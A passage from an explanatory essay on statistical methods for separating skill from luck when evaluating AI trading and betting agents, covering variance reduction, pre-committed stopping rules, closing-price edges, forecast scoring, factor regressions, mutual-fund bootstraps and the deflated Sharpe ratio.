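Alpha Arena was a paired comparison, since all the models faced the same prices. But if one model bets on rising prices and another on falling prices, their results are negatively correlated, so sharing a market makes the difference between their results noisier. Pairing also doesn't show whether either model makes money in general, or whether the better one would still be better in another market.

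In a simulation, evaluators can also give both agents the same chance events, a technique called common random numbers. Two vending agents would face the same weather on day 57 and the same random variation in demand. The simulator should tie each random number to a particular event, such as the weather on a given day. If it takes the next number from a list instead, one extra action by one agent shifts every number after it, and the agents no longer face the same events. Where another language model writes the suppliers' replies, as in Vending-Bench, the match can only be partial.

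Rare opportunities need a different approach from drawing episodes at random. Suppose 1% of episodes offer a chance to win 600 units, and the agent succeeds one time in ten. The other 99% return 0.6 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's true average is then about 1.19 units per unit staked. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn episodes has a 37% chance of containing no big win, and the standard error of its average return is 0.60.

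The evaluator can instead use 500 episodes that offer the big opportunity and 500 that don't, average each group separately, and combine the averages with weights of 1% and 99%. This reduces the standard error to 0.09, a level that would otherwise take about 43 times as many episodes to reach. The method comes from rare-event simulation, where engineers make failures artificially common and then correct for it.

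This method works only if the evaluator can recognise an opportunity before its outcome and knows how often such opportunities occur. If the true share is 0.5% instead of 1%, the agent's average is 0.90, and the apparent profit is a loss. The agent might also notice the unusual number of opportunities and behave differently. The method can't speed up the long-shot test, because every bet there is already a rare opportunity and the win rate is the unknown.

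### Fixing the stopping rule

Suppose an owner ends the test at the first win. If that win comes on bet N, the gross return is 50/N per unit staked. For a no-skill player, this figure averages about 4 units over all possible records, although the true average is 1. The player has no expected profit, because the test takes 50 bets on average and pays back 50 units. The reported return is too high because early wins produce short records with very high returns, while late wins produce long records with modest losses.

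An owner who stops the test whenever the balance looks good will approve most players who have no skill. Such a player has a 37% chance of being in profit after exactly 200 long-shot bets, but about an 80% chance of being in profit at some point along the way.

Extending a test after a drought has a similar effect. Suppose the owner stops after 200 bets if the record shows a profit, and otherwise allows another 200. The no-skill player's chance of finishing in profit then rises from 37% to 51%. The extra bets are good evidence in themselves, but the chance rises because only unlucky records get them.

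Andon Labs re-ran Opus 4.8 at other effort levels because its low score was surprising, and found that it did much better with less reasoning. This was a reasonable way to look for a cause, and Andon Labs disclosed it. But routinely re-running only disappointing results can correct scores lowered by bad luck while leaving those raised by good luck unchecked.

Alpha Arena announced the end date of its first season in advance. On 27 October, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later they finished with gains of 22% and 5%. If Nof1 had been free to choose the last day, it could have reported very different results.

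The simplest protection is to write down the number of bets and the pass mark before the first bet, such as 1,500 bets and 40 wins. The plan should also cover interruptions. If the agent goes bankrupt, the run counts as finished with its final balance, and a change of model starts a new test. Bets placed before the plan don't count, since the owner probably wrote the plan because those bets looked promising.

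An owner who wants to be able to stop early can use a confidence sequence or Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. Wald's test tracks the likelihood ratio of a 3% win rate to a 2% win rate. The ratio starts at 1, and each win multiplies it by 1.5 (0.03/0.02) and each loss by about 0.99 (0.97/0.98). For the error rates used here, the owner accepts the agent if the ratio reaches 16, rejects it if the ratio falls to 0.21, and otherwise keeps testing. On average this takes roughly 700 bets for a player without skill and 900 for a skilled agent, although some tests run past 1,400. The long-shot agent's ratio after 200 bets is 2.4, so it would have to keep betting.

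## Removing luck from each episode

An evaluator can reduce the noise in an agent's average return by collecting more episodes or by making each episode's payoff less noisy. To make a payoff less noisy, the evaluator works out how much of it came from chance events and subtracts that amount, without removing the part that came from the agent's skill.

### Subtracting a known source of luck

Suppose an agent runs a simulated vending machine for 100 days. Each day has a 50% chance of being sunny, and the machine sells more on sunny days. The agent can expect 50 sunny days, but it gets 60 and makes $1,000. If a sunny day adds about $20 to profit, the ten extra sunny days added about $200, so the profit adjusted for weather luck is about $800.

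Statisticians call the number of sunny days a control variate. For a payoff X and a control variate W with a known expected value E[W], the adjusted payoff is

X − c × (W − E[W]).

The part in brackets averages zero over many runs. The adjusted payoff therefore has the same expected value as X for any fixed c, which makes it an unbiased estimate. The best c is Cov(X, W)/Var(W), and Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the variance that remains:

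(1 − ρ²) × Var(X),

where ρ is the correlation between X and W. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81%, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many runs.

A poor choice of c doesn't bias the result, but a c more than twice the best value adds noise. Estimating c from earlier runs is safest. The control variate must also be something the agent can't influence. The number of customers, for example, depends partly on the agent's prices, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect of the agent's skill along with the luck.

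### Valuing a position before and after each card

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) developed AIVAT for poker. It applies this idea to every chance event in a game. For example, in a much simpler card game, an agent holds a ticket that pays 40 chips if two cards, each drawn from a freshly shuffled deck, are both red. The ticket is worth 10 chips at the start, 20 after a red first card and nothing after a black one. The luck of each card is the change in the ticket's value when the card is drawn.

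| Cards | Payoff | Luck of first card | Luck of second card | Payoff minus luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, red | 40 | +10 | +20 | 10 |
| Red, black | 0 | +10 | −20 | 10 |
| Black, any | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The adjusted payoff is 10 in every game, which is exactly the expected payoff. The raw payoffs have a standard deviation of 17 chips.

Suppose the dealer offers to buy the ticket for 15 chips after a red first card. An agent that accepts gives up a ticket worth 20. Its adjusted payoff is 15 − 10 = 5 after a red card and 10 after a black one. These average 7.5, which is its true expected payoff. The loss from the bad decision stays in the result because the method subtracts only the changes that the cards caused.

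The values don't have to be right. If we wrongly value the ticket at 16 after a red first card and 4 after a black one, the luck of that card becomes +6 or −6. An agent that keeps the ticket then has an adjusted payoff of 14 or 6, which still averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 4. But the value before each card must be the average of the values after it, weighted by their probabilities. Guessing the starting value separately could bias the estimate.

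Good poker players choose some actions at random, for instance by bluffing with a certain share of their weak hands, so an agent can be lucky in its own choices too. If the evaluator knows how likely the agent was to take each action, AIVAT treats the choice as another chance event. The opponent can't see the agent's private cards, so it would have acted the same way if the agent had held different ones. AIVAT therefore averages over all the hands the agent could have held, giving more weight to hands it was more likely to have played the same way.

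### Results from poker matches

Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to evaluate DeepStack, a poker program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. They report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision would take about 1/44 as many hands (0.15² ≈ 1/44).

Their combined result suggests a somewhat smaller reduction in the number of hands needed. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (a fixed forced bet) per hand before the adjustment and 486 ± 40 after it. The adjustment made the interval 5.5 times narrower, which would otherwise take about 30 times as many hands.

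The adjustment made the biggest difference in the matches against individual players. DeepStack had lost to Dmitry Lesnoy by 87 ± 753, but its adjusted result was a win of 411 ± 138. Luck had inflated its win rate against Muskan Sethi, which the adjustment lowered from 2,144 to 1,009. After adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who completed their 3,000 hands, and ten of those leads were statistically significant.

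A second experiment used 28 tournaments that each continued until one player had lost all their chips. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, so the raw estimate of its chance of winning was 50%, plus or minus about 20 points. AIVAT gave 59%, plus or minus 1.8 points. The value estimate was just a player's share of the chips, so a player holding 60% of them was given a 60% chance of winning.

### What AIVAT needs

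The evaluator must know the probabilities of the chance events. A card game or a simulator provides them, but a real market doesn't.

Better value estimates also remove more luck. In a match between two poker programs, a crude value estimate reduced the standard deviation by 68%. In a tiny version of poker, where Burch and colleagues could calculate nearly perfect values, the reduction was over 99%. It dropped to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random, because they had calculated the values assuming sensible play.

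Adjusting for luck works much better when the evaluator knows how likely the agent was to take each action. The poker program Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 88. Its developers knew these probabilities, and adjusting the result with AIVAT turned it into a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm had only the public record of the hands, so they could adjust for the cards but not for the program's choices. An established method of this kind reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85. Evaluators of an LLM agent usually see only the action it took, so they would have to sample each decision many times to estimate the probabilities.

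A bad value estimate can add noise. Kim and Sandholm trained one on a small sample, and it raised the standard error to 99. Giving less weight to the hands where the estimate was uncertain lowered the standard error to 75, but may introduce a slight bias. They report that this weighting requires 43% fewer hands than the bad estimate did, but the reduction is only about 27% compared with the raw results.

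Evaluators also have to fix the value estimate before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule and tuned the values on the Pluribus hands to make the variance as small as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, when poker players consider 0.1 an immense win rate. They can't all have won, because one player's gain is another's loss. Kim and Sandholm also used the same hands to "prove" that every player had won with a second tuning, and that every player had lost with a third. An evaluator who has no earlier data to build the estimate from can split the episodes into ten equal parts and apply to each part an estimate trained on the other nine.

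### The last price before the outcome

If we used the market price as the long-shot agent's probability of winning, the agent would appear to break even no matter how skilled it was. We would be assuming that the price is right, when the agent's skill consists of finding prices that are wrong. At a price of 2%, each bet is worth 50 × 0.02 = 1 unit before the outcome. Subtracting the change in value then leaves exactly 1 unit for every bet, whether it wins or loses.

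A later price can avoid this problem. The closing price is the last one before the event, when the market has taken in more information. If it is accurate, a bet bought at 2% that closes at 3% was worth 1.5 units for a stake of 1. It had an edge of 50%, and we know this before anyone wins. The general formula for the edge is

closing probability / purchase price − 1.

A single price rise is weak evidence of skill, since prices also move by chance. But an agent with no skill should have an average edge of zero, and the average settles quickly. Suppose a skilled agent's bets close at 3% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard deviation of a bet's estimated value is then 0.5 units, compared with 8.5 for its payoff. If closing prices are independent and vary as much for an agent with no skill, telling the two agents apart takes fewer than ten bets using estimated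 values, compared with 1,400 using payoffs.

The long-shot agent's return was +75%. If its 200 bets closed at 2% on average, the whole profit was probably luck. If they closed at 3%, about 50 points came from skill and 25 from luck.

There is some evidence that late prices are better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which LLMs forecast events traded on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Several models were more accurate than the market long before an event was settled, but the market was more accurate than they were in the final hours.

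A closing price is useless, though, if it already reflects the result. Some sports markets stay open during the match. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) excluded Kalshi events whose listed closing time came more than an hour after the outcome. A final price of 99% on a bet that has already won is almost the same as the payoff, so it includes the same luck. The evaluator should take the last price before the match starts or the news comes out.

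Prices are also unreliable when few people trade. In January 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month and an even higher chance of more than three, which is impossible because any month with more than three inches also has more than two. In a market this thin, an agent's own purchase might push the price from 2% to 3% and make it look as if the agent had an edge. Bookmakers' odds also need a correction for the bookmaker's margin. If KellyBench's 5.3% margin were spread evenly over the outcomes, odds that imply 3% would mean about 2.85%, and less if the bookmaker took more of its margin from long shots.

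The opposite error happens when an agent trades on information that the market price reflects only once the outcome is known. In a live test by Gu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 traded a contract on whether America's oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels. The government had announced a large release of oil, but Gemini 3 noticed that the official count would take place before the shipments could affect it. It bought at 12 cents, and the price rose to 87 cents after the count came out the next day. Judging the trade by the price just before publication might have shown no edge.

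### Scoring forecasts instead of bets

If an agent states a probability for each event, we can score its forecasts directly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has 0.40, although both favor the same outcome.

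Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity.

The Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, while a dollar spent on a 2% contract can return $50. Prophet Arena shows the effect on the intervals. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, that were over by 11 October 2025. To measure returns, they simulated spending $1 in each market on whichever side looked better value according to the model's forecast. These are five of the models, all of them now old, with 95% intervals:

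| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | $0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | $0.86 ± 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | $0.91 ± 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | $0.88 ± 0.05 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | $0.81 ± 0.04 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | $0.90 ± 0.04 |

Each model's margin of error on the Brier score is at most about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst of the five models. On returns, the margin is between 29% and 73% of the corresponding gap, and Claude Sonnet 4's interval contains the average return of every other model except Llama-4-Scout.

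However, scoring the forecasts doesn't make the long-shot record any less noisy. If the agent had forecast 3% for every bet against a price of 2%, each win would improve its total Brier score relative to the market by 0.0195, and each loss would worsen it by 0.0005. With seven wins and 193 losses, the agent would beat the market by 0.04. But this total depends only on the number of wins, so it is exactly as noisy as counting them. Scoring helps when the agent also forecasts many events it doesn't bet on, or when it gives different probabilities to different bets and we can check whether the likelier ones win more often.

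### Accuracy without profit, and profit without accuracy

A good score doesn't guarantee a profit. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. Market prices imply 10%, 89% and 1%, and the forecaster predicts 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better expected Brier score. If it bets on the first outcome, where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents and loses half its stake on average.

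A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still make a good bet. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, the market price implies 50%, and the forecaster estimates 90%. The forecaster overestimates how good the bet is, but it still buys a contract worth 60 cents for 50 cents.

Gu and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. It applies to bets whose size grows in a particular way with the disagreement between forecast and price:

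expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the forecaster scores than the market, and the divergence measures how far its forecast is from the price. The liquidity loss is the cost of moving the price by trading. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no contract, the rule is to buy 2 × (forecast − price) contracts. In the last example, that is 0.8 contracts with an expected profit of 10 cents each, or $0.08. The market is off by 0.1 and the forecaster by 0.3, so the score gap is 0.1² − 0.3² = −0.08. The divergence is 0.4² = 0.16, and the two add up to the $0.08 profit.

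Gu and colleagues applied this betting rule to 94,453 forecasts from 18 newer models and prompt variants, using recorded prices and assuming the trades didn't move them. Five of the 18 were significantly more accurate than the market, including Claude Fable 5, which returned 29%. One variant of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still returned 17%, because its divergence outweighed its score gap. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't rule out skill at choosing bets.

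The formula also holds for the actual profit on each bet, but applying it that way doesn't separate skill from luck. The divergence is fixed when the agent places the bet, so the score gap contains all the luck of the outcome. In the live test, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, and the formula attributes 72 percentage points of the 80% return to accuracy. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The oil contract alone earned $46, more than a quarter of the profit.

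Bets far from the market price resemble the long-shot agent's. When a model's estimate differed from the price by 50 percentage points or more, its bet usually lost, but a winning bet could return many times its stake. In the Dallas rain market, Gemini 3 cited weather data and put the chance of more than two inches at 22%. A contract against that much rain cost 5 cents and paid $1, a return of 1900%.

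The hit rate is a poor guide to whether such bets pay. Among disagreements of at least 90 points, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 together won 2.9% of the time and returned +76%, while three older models together won 2.7% of the time and lost 58%. The two groups used different staking rules, and judging by the size of the data, the +76% return seems to come from only about five wins.

### Separating the market's return from the agent's

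Shares have no final outcome to forecast, but they tend to rise and fall together, and this shared movement is a large source of luck. A factor regression estimates how strongly an agent's returns follow the market and common investment styles, such as buying fast-growing companies or recent winners:

agent's return = alpha + β₁ × market return + β₂ × style return + … + error.

The agent's and the market's returns are measured above the interest on Treasury bills. Each β is an exposure, and alpha is the return that the exposures don't explain. This alpha is unrelated to the tail index. If an agent has a market exposure of 0.5 and the market beats Treasury bills by 20 points, the exposure accounts for 10 points of the agent's return. If the agent beats Treasury bills by 13 points, its alpha is the remaining 3 points.

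A control variate removes only the unexpected part of the market's return. The regression also removes the expected part, because an owner can buy the same market exposure cheaply through an index fund. An agent with an alpha of zero may still make money, but its owner doesn't need the agent to earn that return.

### 91 runs without a significant alpha

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market: the rally of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000, chooses among 56 large companies after every fifth trading day, and can hold up to ten of them. Orders fill at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. Some runs disguised company names and dates in case a model remembered the period.

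No run had a significant alpha after the regression accounted for the market, company size, growth and momentum. In the median run, exposure to these factors made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to +0.1%.

A single run was unlikely to show a significant alpha, because the standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year and the alpha would have had to be about 14%. Detecting a true alpha of 3% a year at the error rates from the long-shot test would take about 36 years of daily returns.

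The exposures explain results that might look like skill. All six models lost less than the market in 2022 because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they missed much of the rebound. A simple trend-following rule made 67% that year, more than any agent.

Wang also judged the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, which provide far more data than 91 final returns. Over the next five days, the average decision did 0.10% worse than the index, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. The shares that agents sold later beat the index by 0.32%.

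To see what chance would have produced, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected without skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, whereas chance alone would put four or five at each end.

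This comparison excludes any gain from picking the right sector or the right day, so it tests only the choice of stock. In a similar test on whole portfolios, the agents ranked at the 48th percentile against stocks from the same sectors and at the 55th against stocks from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped slightly.

All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but the news scores were almost unrelated to the following week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns changed by only −0.3 points on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

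### The same question in China

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing ten LLM agents on the 300 companies in China's CSI300 index. Their benchmark, KTD-FIN, covers January 2024 to April 2026 and hides company names and dates. Market and style exposure explained most of the agents' returns. Stock selection added about nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

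KTD-FIN calculates the exposures every day, whereas Wang's regression estimates one average exposure for the whole period. If an agent moves in and out of the market, for example by cutting stocks from 69% to 14% of its portfolio during a crash, a regression with a constant exposure can count good or bad timing as alpha. Daily attribution separates stock selection from timing.

Both studies limited how much skill the agents could show. Zhu and colleagues gave them only prices and trading volumes, so an agent good at reading company reports could not use that skill. Wang tested small and mid-size models on some of the most closely watched companies in the world, where mispriced shares are hard to find.

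Factor regression is also less useful when a few big wins make the return. In Wang's median run, the factors explained 66% of the variance in daily returns, which improves precision about as much as tripling the data. But if an agent's profit comes from one small company that doubles after a takeover bid, market and style factors explain almost none of it, so nearly all the luck stays in the alpha.

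## Comparing the agent with players who have no skill

An agent usually attracts attention because its record stands out. But with enough agents, some record will stand out even if none of them has skill, and analysing only the winner can't correct for that.

Suppose 20 no-skill agents each independently place 200 long-shot bets. Each has an 11% chance of winning seven or more, so the chance that none of them does is 0.891^20, or about 10%. The chance that at least one matches or beats the long-shot agent's +75% return is therefore about 90%.

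If an owner chose the long-shot agent because it did best out of 20 agents, we have to compare its seven wins with the best record among 20 players who have no skill.

| No-skill agents | Chance that at least one wins 7 or more | Median number of wins for the best one | Wins that the best one reaches less than 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 90% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10 | 13 |
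| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 12 | 15 |

A pass mark of 11 wins guards against passing the luckiest of 20 unskilled agents, but a skilled agent that wins 3% of its bets reaches it only 4% of the time. Longer records fix this, and the increase in length is manageable. Testing one agent took about 1,400 bets. Keeping the same error rates takes about 2,900 bets per agent with 20 candidates and about 4,700 with 1,000.

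The table assumes that the agents' bets are independent. If all 20 agents made the same bets, they would all have the same number of wins. The chance that the best one had at least seven would then be only 11%, but if it did, the other 19 would too. An evaluator who thought the agents were independent would consider that result impossible without skill.

### Simulating a whole industry without skill

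Mutual fund researchers have thousands of candidates, with records of different lengths and risks, so no simple formula describes what luck would produce. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, built the no-skill distribution from the funds' own returns:

1. Regress each fund's monthly returns on the market and on three styles: small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. Save the fund's alpha, its exposures and its residuals, which are the parts of each month's return that the regression leaves unexplained.
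2. Set alpha to zero.
3. Draw as many residuals at random, with replacement, as the fund has months. Add them to the returns that the fund's exposures would have earned. This gives an artificial history of a fund with the same risks and no skill.
4. Run the regression again on the artificial history. Any alpha it finds is luck.
5. Do this for every fund and rank the results.
6. Repeat 1,000 times. Compare the best real fund with the 1,000 artificial winners, the second-best with the 1,000 runners-up, and so on.

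Ranking by alpha would fill the top places with young and risky funds, because their alpha estimates are the noisiest. Kosowski and colleagues therefore mostly ranked funds by the t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error. AI leaderboards have the same problem, because an agent that stakes 20% of its bankroll on each bet will finish near the top or the bottom more often than one that stakes 1%, whatever their skill.

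The data covered American stock funds from 1975 to 2002. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, luck alone would have given nine an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 had one that high. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that a sizable minority of managers, mainly in growth funds, pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs.

### Resampling the same months for every fund

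Their main method draws each fund's residuals separately, which treats the funds' luck as independent. But many funds own the same shares, so a surprise that helps one often helps others in the same month. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, preserved this connection by using the same randomly drawn months for every fund and for the market and style returns. Each of their 10,000 simulations drew 273 months, with replacement, from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006.

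The results were much worse for fund managers. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year after costs. The simulations gave every fund a true alpha of zero, yet in about 90% of them the fund at that rank had a higher t-statistic than the real one. This is probably because most real funds had negative true alphas, so even the lucky ones did worse than they would have with a true alpha of zero.

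The result also depends on which costs the no-skill manager has to cover. A manager with zero alpha after fees is good enough to earn back the fees, while one with zero alpha before fees earns back only trading costs and is easier to beat. Some managers did better than this second benchmark. Before fees, true alphas seemed to have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which would put roughly one fund in six above +1.25% a year.

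Fama and French also examined why the two studies disagreed. The percentage in the table is the share of no-skill simulations in which the 95th-percentile fund had a lower t-statistic than the real fund at that rank. If no fund had any skill and all covered their costs exactly, this share would typically be around 50%.

| Version of the test, after costs | Simulations below the real result |
| --- | --- |
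| Kosowski and colleagues' test, 1975–2002 | over 99% |
| Same, but with the same months drawn for every fund | 82% |
| Also with Fama and French's rules for including funds | 68% |
| Also with their period, 1984–2006 | 24% |

More than half of the drop comes from changing the period. Perhaps skilled managers were more common in the 1970s, or the older data may be biased in favour of successful funds. Comparing an agent with simulated no-skill players can also give different answers in different periods, even when the simulation is good.

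Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, ran both bootstraps on British funds. The abstract of an earlier version reports that, before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under Kosowski and colleagues' method and all failed under Fama and French's.

### Testing the tests

Harvey and Liu checked both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. To make the data, they removed the alphas from real fund returns, then added a positive alpha to a chosen share of the funds. They could then count each method's false positives and false negatives.

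Kosowski and colleagues' test too often found skill where there was none. At the 5% level, this should happen 5% of the time, but in five-year samples it happened between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the rank examined. In the full sample from 1984 to 2018, the false-positive rate at some ranks was around 40% when it should have been 10%.

Fama and French's test failed to detect skill too often. When 5% of funds had substantial skill, the test detected it at most 15% of the time, even at the more lenient 10% significance level.

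The cause was a side effect of drawing the same months for every fund. A fund that existed for only 23 months might appear in from 11 to about 42 of the drawn months. With as few as 11 months, the t-statistic can be enormous by chance, and these extreme values raise the t-statistic that real funds need to show skill. Fama and French had expected that funds with too many months would offset those with too few. But going from 24 months to 36 hardly changes the distribution of the t-statistic, while going from 24 to 12 makes extreme values much more common.

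Harvey and Liu still recommend drawing the same months for every fund, with one of two repairs. The simpler one excludes funds with fewer than 60 months of returns. The other keeps funds with at least 12 months but drops implausible t-statistics from each simulation. A t-statistic is implausible if it falls outside the range the fund produces when resampled with its full number of months. This removes only about 15 of 2,876 funds per simulation. With these repairs, the evidence for skilled managers is stronger than Fama and French found but weaker than Kosowski and colleagues found.

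Even a repaired test often misses skill. With the 60-month minimum and 5% of funds skilled, the test based on the best fund's t-statistic detected skill only 22% of the time. On average, the highest alpha among the unskilled funds was larger than the highest among the skilled ones, because there were 19 times as many unskilled funds and so many more chances for one to be lucky.

The natural way to apply Fama and French's method to AI agents that trade in the same market is to draw whole days and keep every agent's result on each day drawn. The comparison should exclude agents with only a few days of trading.

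### How many of the winners are lucky?

These bootstraps test whether anyone in the group has skill. An owner choosing several agents also needs to know how many of the apparent winners were only lucky. If 100 of 1,000 long-shot agents are skilled, a pass mark of eight wins lets through about 25 skilled agents and 44 unskilled ones, so nearly two thirds of those that pass are false discoveries.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimate that number when nobody knows how many funds are skilled. At a significance level γ, the expected share of all funds that look skilled by luck is

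π₀ × γ/2,

where π₀ is the share of funds with a true alpha of zero. The division by 2 is there because half of the false discoveries are unlucky funds that look bad. If π₀ is 75% and γ is 10%, 3.75% of all funds will look skilled by luck. If 5.6% of funds look skilled, only about 1.8% really are.

The method uses the funds' p-values to estimate π₀, the share of funds with a true alpha of zero. A fund's p-value is the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have a result at least as extreme as the one observed. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for funds with zero alpha, while other funds mostly have low ones. Suppose 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6. If every fund had zero alpha, 40% would have p-values that high, so π₀ is about 30/40, or 75%.

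Barras and colleagues applied this to 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% were skilled, a share too small to distinguish from none. Adding back the funds' expenses, but not their trading costs, raised the skilled share to 9.6%.

The method assumes that skilled funds rarely have high p-values, which is often false when returns are noisy. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found in simulations that the method misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of +2% or −2% a year as having zero alpha. In a reply with the same title, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) argued that the bias is much smaller under other reasonable assumptions, and that the method works far better with data up to 2018.

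Long shots have the same problem. About 63% of no-skill agents win four or fewer of their 200 bets, so we could estimate the number of no-skill agents by counting all agents with four or fewer wins and dividing by 0.63. This estimate would be too high, because 28% of skilled agents also win four or fewer. If 10% of the agents are skilled, this method would put the skilled share at about 5.5%.

More information about each candidate can help identify the skilled ones. *Mutual funds conditional performance free of data snooping bias* adds fund characteristics to the method, which then detects more of the skilled funds in simulations. For betting agents, the average edge at closing prices would be an obvious characteristic to add.

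### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Often the candidates are versions of one agent, or strategies that an agent tried before reporting the best. Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio, from 2014, corrects for this. A Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The correction first estimates how high the best Sharpe ratio would be if all the strategies were worthless. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives this bar as

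S₀ = √V × [0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N)) + 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)].

N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below with probability q. The part in square brackets is 1.6 for 10 strategies, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000, so the bar rises slowly as more are tried. If only one strategy is tried, as when someone commits to it in advance, the bar is zero.

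The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

Φ((S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)),

where S is the best strategy's Sharpe ratio and T is the number of returns. Φ converts the result into a probability, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. S and S₀ have to use the same period as the returns, so daily returns need daily Sharpe ratios.

Skewness, g₃, is positive when the extreme results are mostly gains and negative when they are mostly losses. Kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common. Suppose only one strategy was tried, and it had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over 60 months. The formula gives 0.99 if its returns follow a bell curve, but 0.96 if they have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, as they might for a seller of insurance.

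Positive skewness raises the score, which is dangerous when one win produces the return. The venture investor from the first section had 200 stakes that together paid back 160 units and one that paid 1,000. The Sharpe ratio per stake is 0.068, about 0.96 standard errors above zero using the simplest standard error, 1/√201. That is weak evidence of skill. But the large payoff also produces a skewness of about 14 and a kurtosis of about 199, and when the formula includes these, the score is 0.97, which is a pass. If the payoff had been 2,000 units, the score would be almost the same.

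The formula can classify an investor as skilled because of a single win. It relies on the sample variance, skewness and kurtosis converging as data accumulate. The variance doesn't converge if the payoffs' tail index is 2 or less, and the kurtosis doesn't if the index is 4 or less. For such payoffs, simulating no-skill players is safer than using the formula.

### When a language model searches for strategies

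An AI agent can test 100 strategies before its owner sees one result. Gencay built a system that recorded every strategy an LLM tested and used that count as N. The LLM combined indicators and trading rules from a fixed menu, which prevented it from using future prices. It designed strategies for 453 large American stocks using data from 2017 to 2021. Gencay then tested the best on data from 2022 to 2025, including trading costs.

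GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks equally. After 102 recorded trials, the bar was 1.21. When returns are close to a bell curve, the formula is roughly Φ(gap × √years). Here, (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07 and Φ(1.07) = 0.86, so the strategy failed. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

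The result depends on what we count as a trial. The valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of indicators, which means many were variations on the same idea. If we set N to 22 and keep the same spread of Sharpe ratios, the bar falls to 0.93 and the score rises to just under 0.96, which is high enough to pass. Judging by the next four years, it would have been wrong to pass it.

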